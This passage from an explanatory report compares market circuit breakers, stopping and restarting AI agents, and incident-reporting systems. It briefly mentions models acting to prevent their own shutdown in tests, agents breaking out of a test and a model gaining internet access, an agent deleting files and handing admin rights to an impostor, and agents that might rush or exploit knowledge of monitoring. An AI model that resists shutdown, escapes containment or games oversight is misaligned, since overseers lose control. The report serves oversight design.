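The researchers then looked for these effects in trades of S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article for MIT's business school, Vereckey reports that as the index got closer to a limit, prices swung more, large falls became more likely and trading volume rose. The swings also grew faster the closer the index came. These findings fit the model, but prices usually swing more in a falling market whether or not a halt is near, so some of the pattern would probably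 have appeared without one.

### China in January 2016

China introduced a market-wide halt at the start of 2016, after extreme price movements the year before. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, moved 5 percent from the previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5 percent, and its loss reached 7 percent seven minutes after trading resumed.

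On Thursday 7 January that took only one minute, according to the German broadcaster DW. HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) puts the Shanghai closure at 9:58 a.m., 28 minutes after the opening. The first halt took up 15 of those minutes, so investors had been able to trade for about 13. By the end of the day, prices were 12 percent lower in Shanghai and 15 percent lower in Shenzhen than on 31 December, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

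The Chinese securities regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said the halts had not been the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* quotes the regulator's explanation that the rule had a "magnet effect", which led investors to sell as the index approached the limits.

In *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (Fortune, 2016), analysts and investors said the limits were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who wanted to sell had reason to hurry. Hui Chen, one of the model's authors, also thinks China needed wider limits than the United States because its share prices normally move more. The speed of the second fall is consistent with the magnet effect, but the first halt had also delayed selling for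 15 minutes, and some of those sales would have come anyway.

The American halt of 27 October 1997 went much the same way. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m., when the Dow had fallen 350 points, and resumed half an hour later. In the next 24 minutes the Dow fell another 200 points and reached the second limit, which closed the market for the day. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review of American halts by the exchanges and FINRA, records the common view that these limits were also too low. The first was a fall of only 4.54 percent, which the Dow had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. The narrow gap between the two limits, and the threat of an early close, may have added to the selling.

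### Exchange-traded funds in August 2015

Pausing trading in individual stocks can cause trouble for other investments that depend on their prices. An exchange-traded fund, or ETF, owns a basket of shares and is itself traded on an exchange. Traders normally keep the fund's price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other, but to do this they need to know what the basket is worth.

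On the morning of 24 August 2015, American share prices fell sharply. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, safeguards against sell-offs kept nearly half of the securities that ETFs held from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. ETF prices plunged. The Limit Up-Limit Down mechanism paused trading 1,278 times, and 1,058 of those pauses were in just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly ETFs, an average of more than three pauses per product.

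WisdomTree's *ETFs* (2016) compares one of the company's own ETFs, which held Japanese shares, with funds that held American shares. The Tokyo market had already closed, so traders had a closing price for every share in the Japanese fund, and it traded in an orderly way. The funds that held American shares were harder to value because trading in those shares kept pausing. Traders allowed for the uncertainty by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices.

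WisdomTree had a commercial interest in blaming the pauses, and the pauses do not explain everything. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index was also extremely volatile, although every Nasdaq share had opened on time. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) found that the quarter of ETFs with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. ETFs whose prices normally moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that followed it least. Gerig and Murphy suggest that investors who wanted to sell American shares quickly may have sold these funds first. Most likely, heavy selling and a shortage of buyers set off the pauses, which then made the funds harder to price.

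### The four American halts of March 2020

The current American limits first stopped the whole market in March 2020, when investors were taking in the news about COVID-19. The S&P 500 reached the 7 percent limit on four days, for which the Working Group gives these figures:

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
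| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm. Soon after trading resumed, prices were about as steady as on other days in that turbulent spring. The group also found no magnet effect, in which a limit draws prices toward it, at 7 or 13 percent. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 percent but reversed before reaching the 7 percent limit, and on 16 March it reversed within a percentage point of the 13 percent limit. After each halt at 7 percent, the index kept falling and stopped at a different level, which suggested to the group that the limits were not attracting it.

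The World Federation of Exchanges reports a similar result from a separate study in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and selling pressure eased afterwards. However, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell were more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in a single stock.

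Both studies come from bodies that represent exchanges, which run the halts. A more serious limitation is that three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so investors had almost no time to rush to trade before them. The index approached the limit slowly only once, over about two hours on 18 March.

The American results also conflict less with Chen's model than they first appear to. In the model, a halt lasts until the end of the day. An American investor who fails to sell before the 7 percent limit has less to fear, because she has to wait only 15 minutes. Only the 20 percent limit ends trading for the day, as the halt in the model does. The index has never reached that limit, and the Working Group drew no conclusion about it. China's second limit also closed the market for the day, and the Chinese index reached it twice in four days. It seems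 likely that short halts at widely spaced limits do little to attract selling, while the threat of a long closure can attract a lot when the limit is near.

Chen thinks the market would probably have been fine without the March halts. He saw no obvious signs that it had stopped working properly as the index approached the limit. He recommends that regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying only on how far prices have fallen.

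The halts also showed that markets for related products still did not stop together. CME, the main futures exchange, had to halt trading by hand, which took about a minute each time. Investors traded about 4,400 contracts during those delays. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that were recorded after the halts began. CME's overnight limit had stopped futures prices from falling more than 5 percent, so share traders could not tell whether the market was about to open 7 percent down. CME has since changed that limit to 7 percent.

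### Judging a halt without a comparison

Nobody can observe how markets would have moved on 18 March 2020 without the trading halt. Comparing the minutes before and after a halt is misleading, because halts start at unusually bad moments, which tend to pass even without a halt. Similarly, a patient who sees a doctor on the worst day of a cold will probably feel better the next day whatever the doctor does.

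The Working Group therefore also compared the four days with other volatile days that spring. This comparison is fairer, but those days had no halt because prices fell less. The World Federation of Exchanges compared the smallest companies in the S&P 500 with similar companies just outside it and found no significant difference. This shows that belonging to the index did not change the effect of a halt, but not what that effect was, because trading had stopped in both groups.

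Chen and colleagues can run their model market with and without a halt, but the result depends on the model's assumptions. Their study of futures uses the distance to the nearest price limit, which changes constantly, so it doesn't have to rely on a handful of halts. It is still hard to separate the effect of an approaching limit from the effect of whatever is making prices fall.

Developers of AI agents are in a better position because they can put the same agents through the same events with and without a halt, as Wang and Saxena did in their simulated market. They could also randomly assign different limits to copies of an agent and compare how the copies behave.

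### Agents near a limit

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI agents rush to act before a halt, so the lessons here are inferences from markets. An agent's training or instructions may favour finishing a task, which a halt would prevent, so it may have a reason to rush even though it has no savings to protect. The risk is probably greatest when many agents share a limit. Suppose a company freezes all its purchasing agents once they have spent $600,000 in a day, and each agent can see the running total. At $580,000, an agent with an order to place has a reason to do so immediately, perhaps without comparing prices, before other agents use up the rest, and each hurried order brings the freeze closer for the others.

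The company could hide the total from its agents. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that operators of agent markets withhold the details of monitoring and oversight from agents to prevent them from exploiting that information. But the Brady task force wanted investors to know about halts in advance so that they would not rely on always being able to sell, and an agent can plan better if it knows that it may have to stop halfway. A sensible compromise would be to tell agents that halts happen and what will happen to unfinished work, but not how close the next halt is.

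Agents could also react to a limit in ways that make old logs a poor basis for setting it. Chen and colleagues warn that regulators who use price data from before halts were introduced can greatly underestimate how often halts will occur, and so set the limit too tight. A deployer that sets a limit from past runs should therefore count the halts again once the limit is in force.

The experience of the ETFs suggests checking what depends on an agent before pausing it. If a company freezes the agent that tracks its office supplies, the purchasing agents may keep ordering from out-of-date figures. They should at least be told clearly when the figures stopped updating. Pausing and restarting the agent every few minutes could be worse than stopping it for an hour, just as American shares that kept pausing were harder to value than Japanese shares that had closed. Agents also hand tasks to one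 another, so Tomašev and colleagues want systems to track delegated tasks and be able to stop those too.

A deployer that uses several limits needs to set them far enough apart that recovering from the first halt does not trigger the second. Suppose a company receives 10 purchase requests a minute and pauses its agents for 15 minutes. When they restart, 150 requests are waiting. If the agents start on all of them at once, they will exceed an emergency limit of 100 new tasks a minute, and the backlog from the pause will cause a full shutdown. The gap of six percentage points between the first two American limits cannot be converted into a number of tasks, but the company can run a test pause, measure the burst of activity that follows, and set the emergency limit well above it.

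## Stopping a running system and letting it resume

Exchanges can pause trading in a stock for five minutes because all trades in it pass through systems that follow the same rule. An AI agent is harder to stop. The company that deployed it may control the agent's program but not the model, and other companies' systems may still carry out instructions the agent sent before it stopped. Usually nobody has decided in advance when the agent may start again.

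Politicians and journalists often ask for a kill switch, a way for an authorised person to stop a system by deliberate command. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that this phrase makes a legal and organisational problem sound like an engineering one. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, thinks any arrangement for stopping a dangerous system has to settle four questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. He begins with technologies that people have been stopping for a long time.

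### From escalators to agents

People sometimes fail to press an escalator's red stop button, even though the danger is visible, anyone may press it, and doing so rarely makes things worse. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall.

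Suddenly halting a chemical plant can itself cause a disaster, such as a runaway reaction or a gas release. Operators have to shut it down in a set order, and American rules assign emergency shutdowns to qualified staff. But other employees may notice the danger first. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and gave the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one.

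Machine builders also distinguish between three categories of stop, which are defined in the international standard IEC 60204-1. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on, so that it can restart quickly. For a machine like a heavy saw, a category 1 stop can be faster than a category 0 stop, because the motor can brake the blade, which would keep spinning if the power were cut. The standard does not allow category 2 for emergency stops, because a machine that still has power can move.

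Stopping one train puts the next one at risk. In 1898, if a train stopped on the line, London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. On modern trains, a passenger alarm raised between stations only alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely. At Holland Park in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody told them so, and when they noticed no response they began climbing out onto the track.

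AI agents combine these difficulties. Perez identifies at least six places where somebody could halt one, mostly under the control of different companies:

| Where to halt the agent | Who usually controls it | Why this may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model developer | The agent's program may still carry out earlier instructions |
| Access to tools | Deployer | The program may try another tool |
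| The server running the program | Deployer or cloud company | The program can start again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model developer | The program keeps running, with some tool calls already sent |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover who may buy chips, not how they run |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | A power cut may damage the logs |

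None of these halts undoes what the agent has already done, such as sending an email or making a payment. The knowledge needed to order a halt is also split among different people. The developer knows the model, the deployer knows the task, and the user may be the only person who has noticed the harm.

In tests, some models have acted to prevent their own shutdown, so deployers must be able to stop an agent without its cooperation. This is possible because a model only produces output, and an ordinary program has to turn that output into an email or a payment. A deployer can revoke that program's passwords no matter what the model writes.

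An agent can also stop too readily. Perez cites one that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger posing as its owner. Something other than the agent therefore has to check who sent a stop command.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,400 incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The May 2026 version had 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his questions, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately answer them for the other 1,400. The models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, whether anything had stopped the system and what it was, and whether anything could have stopped it. Perez fixed the questions before the models began answering them. He resolved the models' disagreements by rules he had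 set in advance, and decided the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm himself.

After he removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases. Government agencies ordered stops in 58, courts ordered them in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. Built-in technical stops, the closest to the popular idea of a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

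In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but something was missing. Perez asked whether that was the legal or institutional authority to use an existing means of stopping, or the technology itself:

| Type of case | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
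| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from false or abusive information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System with no agency | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| System acting on its own over several steps | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The first four rows divide the 632 cases by harm, and the last three divide them by how independently the system acted. Authority was missing in 80 percent of all cases, but technology was usually missing where the system was an agent. Perez's definition of an agent includes self-driving cars, however. Of the 30 agents that lacked a technical stop, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents. The study is useful evidence about AI in general, but a company can't learn much from six cases about stopping an agent that handles its email.

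The 80 percent figure probably makes stops look rarer than they are, because a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to reach the database. It also depends on what counts as a stop. Perez included Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. When a shopping mall withdrew its security robots days after one hit a child, he left the case out because he considered the harm already over. Someone else could reasonably have classified both cases the same way.

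The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of cases, and on whether a stop was feasible in about 60 percent. Perez's statistics imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 63 and 41 percent, so the feasibility judgments are fairly shaky. When he rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five. He also classified deepfakes and similar material as lacking a legal remedy, although no technology can reliably screen them out beforehand either. Classifying them differently would weaken the finding about missing authority.

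### What existing law requires

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contained a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Three of these, one each from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, applied to a running system. The other four applied only to a service or its use. In California, for example, a company must revoke a customer's licence if the customer removes the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

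Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, which must bring it "to a halt in a safe state". Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk. Public authorities may not use the stop button themselves, but national authorities can order a system off the market, and the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A recall can include disabling a system that customers already use, but the ordinary procedure gives the company up to fifteen working days to act.

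The Act does not define a safe state, a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train loaded with crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, relying partly on air brakes. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut down the engine that supplied the brakes with air. The brakes lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure a stopped train. An agent that leaves payments scheduled at a bank can likewise do harm after everyone thinks it has stopped.

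Vietnam's law has the clearest division of duties. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and government agencies can also order a suspension. Korea lets the head of any central government agency require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, but the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build the means to shut a system down. None of the forty documents fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when the system may resume.

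Perez left out laws that regulate older activities, such as driving, in which people now use AI. California has suspended permits for driverless taxis under such laws, so governments have more power to stop AI than his count suggests. They have this power where an agency already grants permission to operate, but no such agency supervises an AI agent that pays invoices or answers a company's email.

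### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The American government used export controls to stop two AI models in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had given Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both models. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

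Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do as much, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government published neither its order nor a specific finding about the danger. It began to loosen the restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Anthropic trained a filter to block the researchers' method. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal.

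Anthropic was technically able to stop its models. It and the government disagreed about the evidence and about who should make the final decision, questions that Perez thinks the phrase "kill switch" obscures. The stop was also much broader than the government had ordered because Anthropic could not narrow it. A developer that can suspend one feature or one group of users can comply with a limited order without cutting off everyone else.

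### OpenAI's central halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system covers models in training and evaluation, not customer products. If Control Room goes down, the models' output stops, much as the Metropolitan Railway's drivers had to treat silence as a sign of danger.

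The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to intervene, so any delay in noticing the problem adds to the response time. An agent making 40 tool calls a minute could make about 23 more in those 35 seconds, and a thousand such agents could make about 23,000. The system is a good way to end an incident that might otherwise last for hours, but it cannot replace limits that block a dangerous action before it happens.

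OpenAI has had to pause its own research more than once. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported a pause in August, after the July 2026 incident in which agents broke out of a test. A research model then gained limited internet access on 20 September, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

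A stop mechanism needs regular testing because it may go unused for months. American rules require chemical plants to inspect and test their emergency shutdown systems. A deployer could test its own stop mechanism by halting a harmless agent without warning and measuring how long its last action takes to stop. No American AI law required OpenAI to show anyone outside the company that it was ready to restart.

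### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would give the government a dedicated power to stop AI systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Department of Homeland Security.

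The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown in proportion to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, warn users, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would verify. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider and 60 days to challenge the order in court, but that request would not suspend the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

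Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January.

Townhall's *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (2026) exaggerates when it warns that the government could shut down AI "on a whim", because the bill requires the department to determine that a covered incident has occurred, and a court can review the order. But the bill defines an incident very broadly. It includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and a strict reader could apply that to many ordinary mistakes. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier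 AI* (2026) raises a different concern, that businesses relying on a model would be stranded when it stopped. The department must consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but the bill does not require either to affect a particular order.

The bill may also be too narrow. It excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the July 2026 incident began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Perez adds that the bill does not cover an agent's servers, processors or power supply, and does not specify the order in which to stop things. The bill also sets no conditions for ending a shutdown, so a company could comply fully with an order and still not know what it had to prove before it could restart its model.

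### Reopening a market and returning an aircraft to service

Exchanges have a separate procedure for reopening. When trading in an American stock pauses, the exchange that lists it collects orders without carrying them out, then reopens trading at the price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose buyers want 300 shares at up to $50, 200 at up to $49 and 400 at up to $48. Sellers offer 200 shares at $47 or more, 400 at $48 or more and 300 at $49 or more. At $48, buyers want 900 shares and sellers offer 600, so 600 can trade. Only 500 could trade at $49 and 200 at $47, so the stock reopens at $48.

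If the reopening price would fall outside a set range, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes, widens the range and tries again. Other exchanges must now wait for this auction, a change that followed the repeated pauses of August 2015. The auction handles the waiting orders together instead of releasing them in a rush. A company restarting its purchasing agents could likewise remove duplicates from the backlog and release the rest at a steady rate.

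Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash, and Europe followed on 12 March. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, later than the other main regulators but still before anyone had established the cause.

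The FAA lifted the ban on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors, act only once for each event, and never push harder than the pilots could pull back. Pilots needed new training, including simulator time. Airlines also had to install the software on each plane, separate some of the wiring, test the sensors, and fly the plane without passengers. European regulators did their own review and lifted their ban in January 2021.

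The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again once Boeing and the airlines had proved that they had removed the danger. It had not set a date in advance, and it did not wait for the accident investigations to finish. Ethiopia published its final report on the second crash in December 2022, two years after the aircraft had resumed flying. The Comets, by contrast, returned to service in 1954 based on guesses about the cause, and another soon crashed.

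Sometimes a system can safely resume even though nobody knows exactly why it failed. The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two incidents with its lithium-ion batteries. Investigators had not found the root cause by April, when the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again with a modified battery system that included a steel box to contain a fire and a vent to carry smoke outside. This is probably the more useful precedent for AI agents, since developers often can't fully explain a model's mistake. If an agent has paid the wrong people for unclear reasons, the company can still make its payment system block payments to any account that a person has not approved.

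### An agent halted partway through its payments

Suppose a company's agent is paying 100 supplier invoices, averaging $2,500 each, on a Friday afternoon. A monitor notices that it has sent money to an account that does not match the company's records, and halts it. The company finds the invoices in five different states:

| State of the invoice | Number | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Paid correctly | 54 | Mark as paid |
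| Paid to the wrong account | 3 | Ask the bank to recover the money and warn the suppliers |
| Payment sent, no answer from the bank | 1 | Find out what happened before trying again |
| Payment scheduled for Monday | 2 | Cancel and check the account |
| Not started | 40 | Hold and check the accounts |

The machine-safety categories help in choosing how to stop the agent. A category 0 stop would kill its program instantly, perhaps after it had sent a payment but before it had recorded the bank's response. A category 1 stop would block new payments, give the program a few seconds to record the response to the last payment, and then kill it. Ordinary code should carry out this stop without relying on the model. A category 2 stop would leave the agent logged in at the bank, which is reasonable while it waits for someone to explain an invoice, but not when it has just sent money to the wrong people.

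The company should revoke the agent's access to the bank first, then stop its program and any other agents it has passed work to. The company also has to turn off any service that automatically restarts the program. These steps won't cancel the two payments scheduled for Monday, because the bank will make them itself. Somebody has to cancel them separately, much as somebody had to secure the train at Lac-Mégantic after its engine was shut down.

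Before repairing anything, the company should save the activity log and anything else needed to replay the run, because a restart could overwrite some of it. It should also get the bank's list of payments, since the agent's log doesn't show whether the payment that got no response went through.

The company may not recover the money from the three wrong payments. Banks can ask for it back, but the recipient may have spent it or may refuse to return it. The company also has to correct anything the payments triggered, such as automatic messages telling the three suppliers that their money was on its way.

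Restarting the agent from the top of the list would send 57 payments a second time, worth about $142,500. To prevent this, each invoice should have a unique reference, and the payment system should reject a second payment with the same reference. This protects the company even if the agent has lost track of which invoices it has paid.

The company then needs evidence that the repair works. Five correct payments under supervision would be weak evidence. The agent got three of its 57 completed payments wrong, so if its errors were random and the repair had changed nothing, it would still have a 76 percent chance of getting the next five right (54/57 to the power of 5) and about a 12 percent chance of getting all 40 remaining payments right. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 1 percent, the company would need about 300 test payments without a mistake, which it could run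 on old invoices without sending any money.

The errors may not be random. If all three wrong payments followed emails announcing new bank details, the company should replay those three cases many times, along with new ones of the same kind. It should also include genuine changes of account, because an agent that refused every change would pass the other tests but fail to pay suppliers whose details had really changed.

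Someone who understands the failure and is not under pressure to get the invoices paid should decide when the agent resumes. Meanwhile, staff can pay urgent invoices by hand. When the agent resumes, it can have new passwords, a limit of perhaps $10,000 a day, and a rule outside the model that blocks payments to unapproved accounts. A person should approve the first few payments, and the company can raise the limit as it confirms from the bank's records that the money is going to the right accounts.

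## Getting incidents and near misses reported

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington through cloud and strong winds. The plane was still 44 miles away when a controller cleared it for the approach. The crew's chart gave 1,800 feet as the minimum altitude for a later part of the route, and the captain took the clearance to mean he could descend to that altitude immediately. The controller assumed the crew would keep clear of the hills. The plane hit a ridge in Virginia at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

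Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ridge. The pilots reported this to a confidential safety programme that United had started that year, and United warned its other pilots. TWA's pilots heard nothing because the airlines had no system for sharing such warnings. Similarly, a company that discovers its agent has been paying the wrong suppliers can correct its own agent, but other companies that use the same model won't know they have a problem.

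### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to punish most of the people who used it. But the FAA also fined pilots and suspended their licences, and it soon accepted that they would speak more freely to another organisation. It asked NASA, which had aviation expertise and no power over licences, to run the programme. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

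A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant writes an account of what went wrong and puts their name and telephone number on a separate part of the form. Analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, read the account and may call the reporter with questions. NASA then date-stamps the part with the name, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. It also removes the airline's name and makes dates and other identifying details vaguer before adding the account to a public database.

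NASA cannot order anyone to fix a problem, but if a report describes a continuing danger, such as a confusing chart or a badly lit taxiway, it alerts the FAA or whoever else can correct it. It also publishes a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, in which pilots can read about other people's mistakes. These ways of passing on warnings were missing in 1974.

In return for a report, the FAA offers limited immunity. It may not use the report itself to punish the reporter. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still put it on the pilot's record, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence, provided that the pilot:

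- broke the rule inadvertently,
- sent the report within ten days,
- has had no other violation in the past five years, and
- did not show a lack of competence to fly.

The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of either to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

ASRS has received more than two million reports, and recently about 100,000 a year. These counts are a poor measure of how dangerous flying is, because the share of mistakes that pilots report can change. Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude mistakes one year and report 10 percent of them. The next year, better training cuts the mistakes to 600, while publicity for the programme raises the share reported to 30 percent. NASA would then receive 180 reports instead of 100, although pilots made 40 percent fewer mistakes. Pilots also have the most reason to report errors that the FAA might detect anyway,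 because those are the ones for which they may need immunity.

A single report can still be valuable. One account of the United crew's escape, sent to every airline, might have saved flight 514.

### Just culture

The ASRS rules are an example of just culture, the principle that people can report honest mistakes without punishment but remain answerable for recklessness and intentional harm. European aviation law protects staff whose actions were "commensurate with their experience and training", but not those guilty of gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

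The hard cases lie between a slip and recklessness. Suppose an employee has to check and approve every payment that her company's AI agent makes. One day she has two hours to review 300 requests, and each takes a minute to check. She checks 120 and approves the other 180 without opening them, and one of those 180 payments goes to a fraudster. This was not a slip, because she knew the rule and broke it.

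A common test for whether to discipline someone is whether a colleague with the same training and workload would have done the same. Suppose an employee approves a fraudulent payment without opening the request. If her whole department does this when it is busy, and the managers know, punishing her will not prevent the next fraud. The company needs more staff or fewer approvals. If her colleagues pass their backlogs to a manager, and she has already been warned about approving requests unopened, discipline is reasonable. If everyone skips the checks but she had noticed that the supplier's name was misspelled, the test excuses her for not opening the request, but probably not for ignoring the misspelling.

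It also matters who judges the case, because the manager who gave her 300 requests has an interest in calling her reckless. Many American airlines run reporting programmes in which representatives of the airline, the union and the FAA review each case and have to agree on the outcome. A company that wants its staff to report problems with agents could likewise include somebody from outside the department on its review panel.

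### Compulsory reports of automated-vehicle crashes

A regulator that needs to hear about every serious event cannot rely on voluntary reports. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers and operators to report crashes involving self-driving systems, and crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on at any point in the previous 30 seconds. They had one day to report the most serious crashes. A 2025 amendment extended this to five days and removed the requirement to report some minor crashes.

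The order has given NHTSA information it could not easily have obtained otherwise, and the agency has used it to open investigations. But the data are hard to interpret. The first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, 273 of them involving Teslas. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, whereas other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if a customer complains, so a company that monitored its cars more closely could look less safe. The figures also left out miles driven, and two companies could report the same crash.

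A legal duty does not guarantee an honest report either. In October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the agency and a $500,000 criminal fine. In 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted some reports months late. NHTSA could catch such failures because a crash leaves a damaged car, and often a police report and witnesses. When an AI agent makes a mistake, people outside the company may never see any evidence of it.

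### Reporting duties for AI

The laws on AI so far require reports mostly of severe harm. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers a "serious incident", which means that an AI system has directly or indirectly led to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or
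- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority within 2 days if it disrupted infrastructure, 10 days if somebody died, and 15 days in most other cases. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the provider.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until those rules apply, Article 73 covers almost nothing. Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of between two and 15 days.

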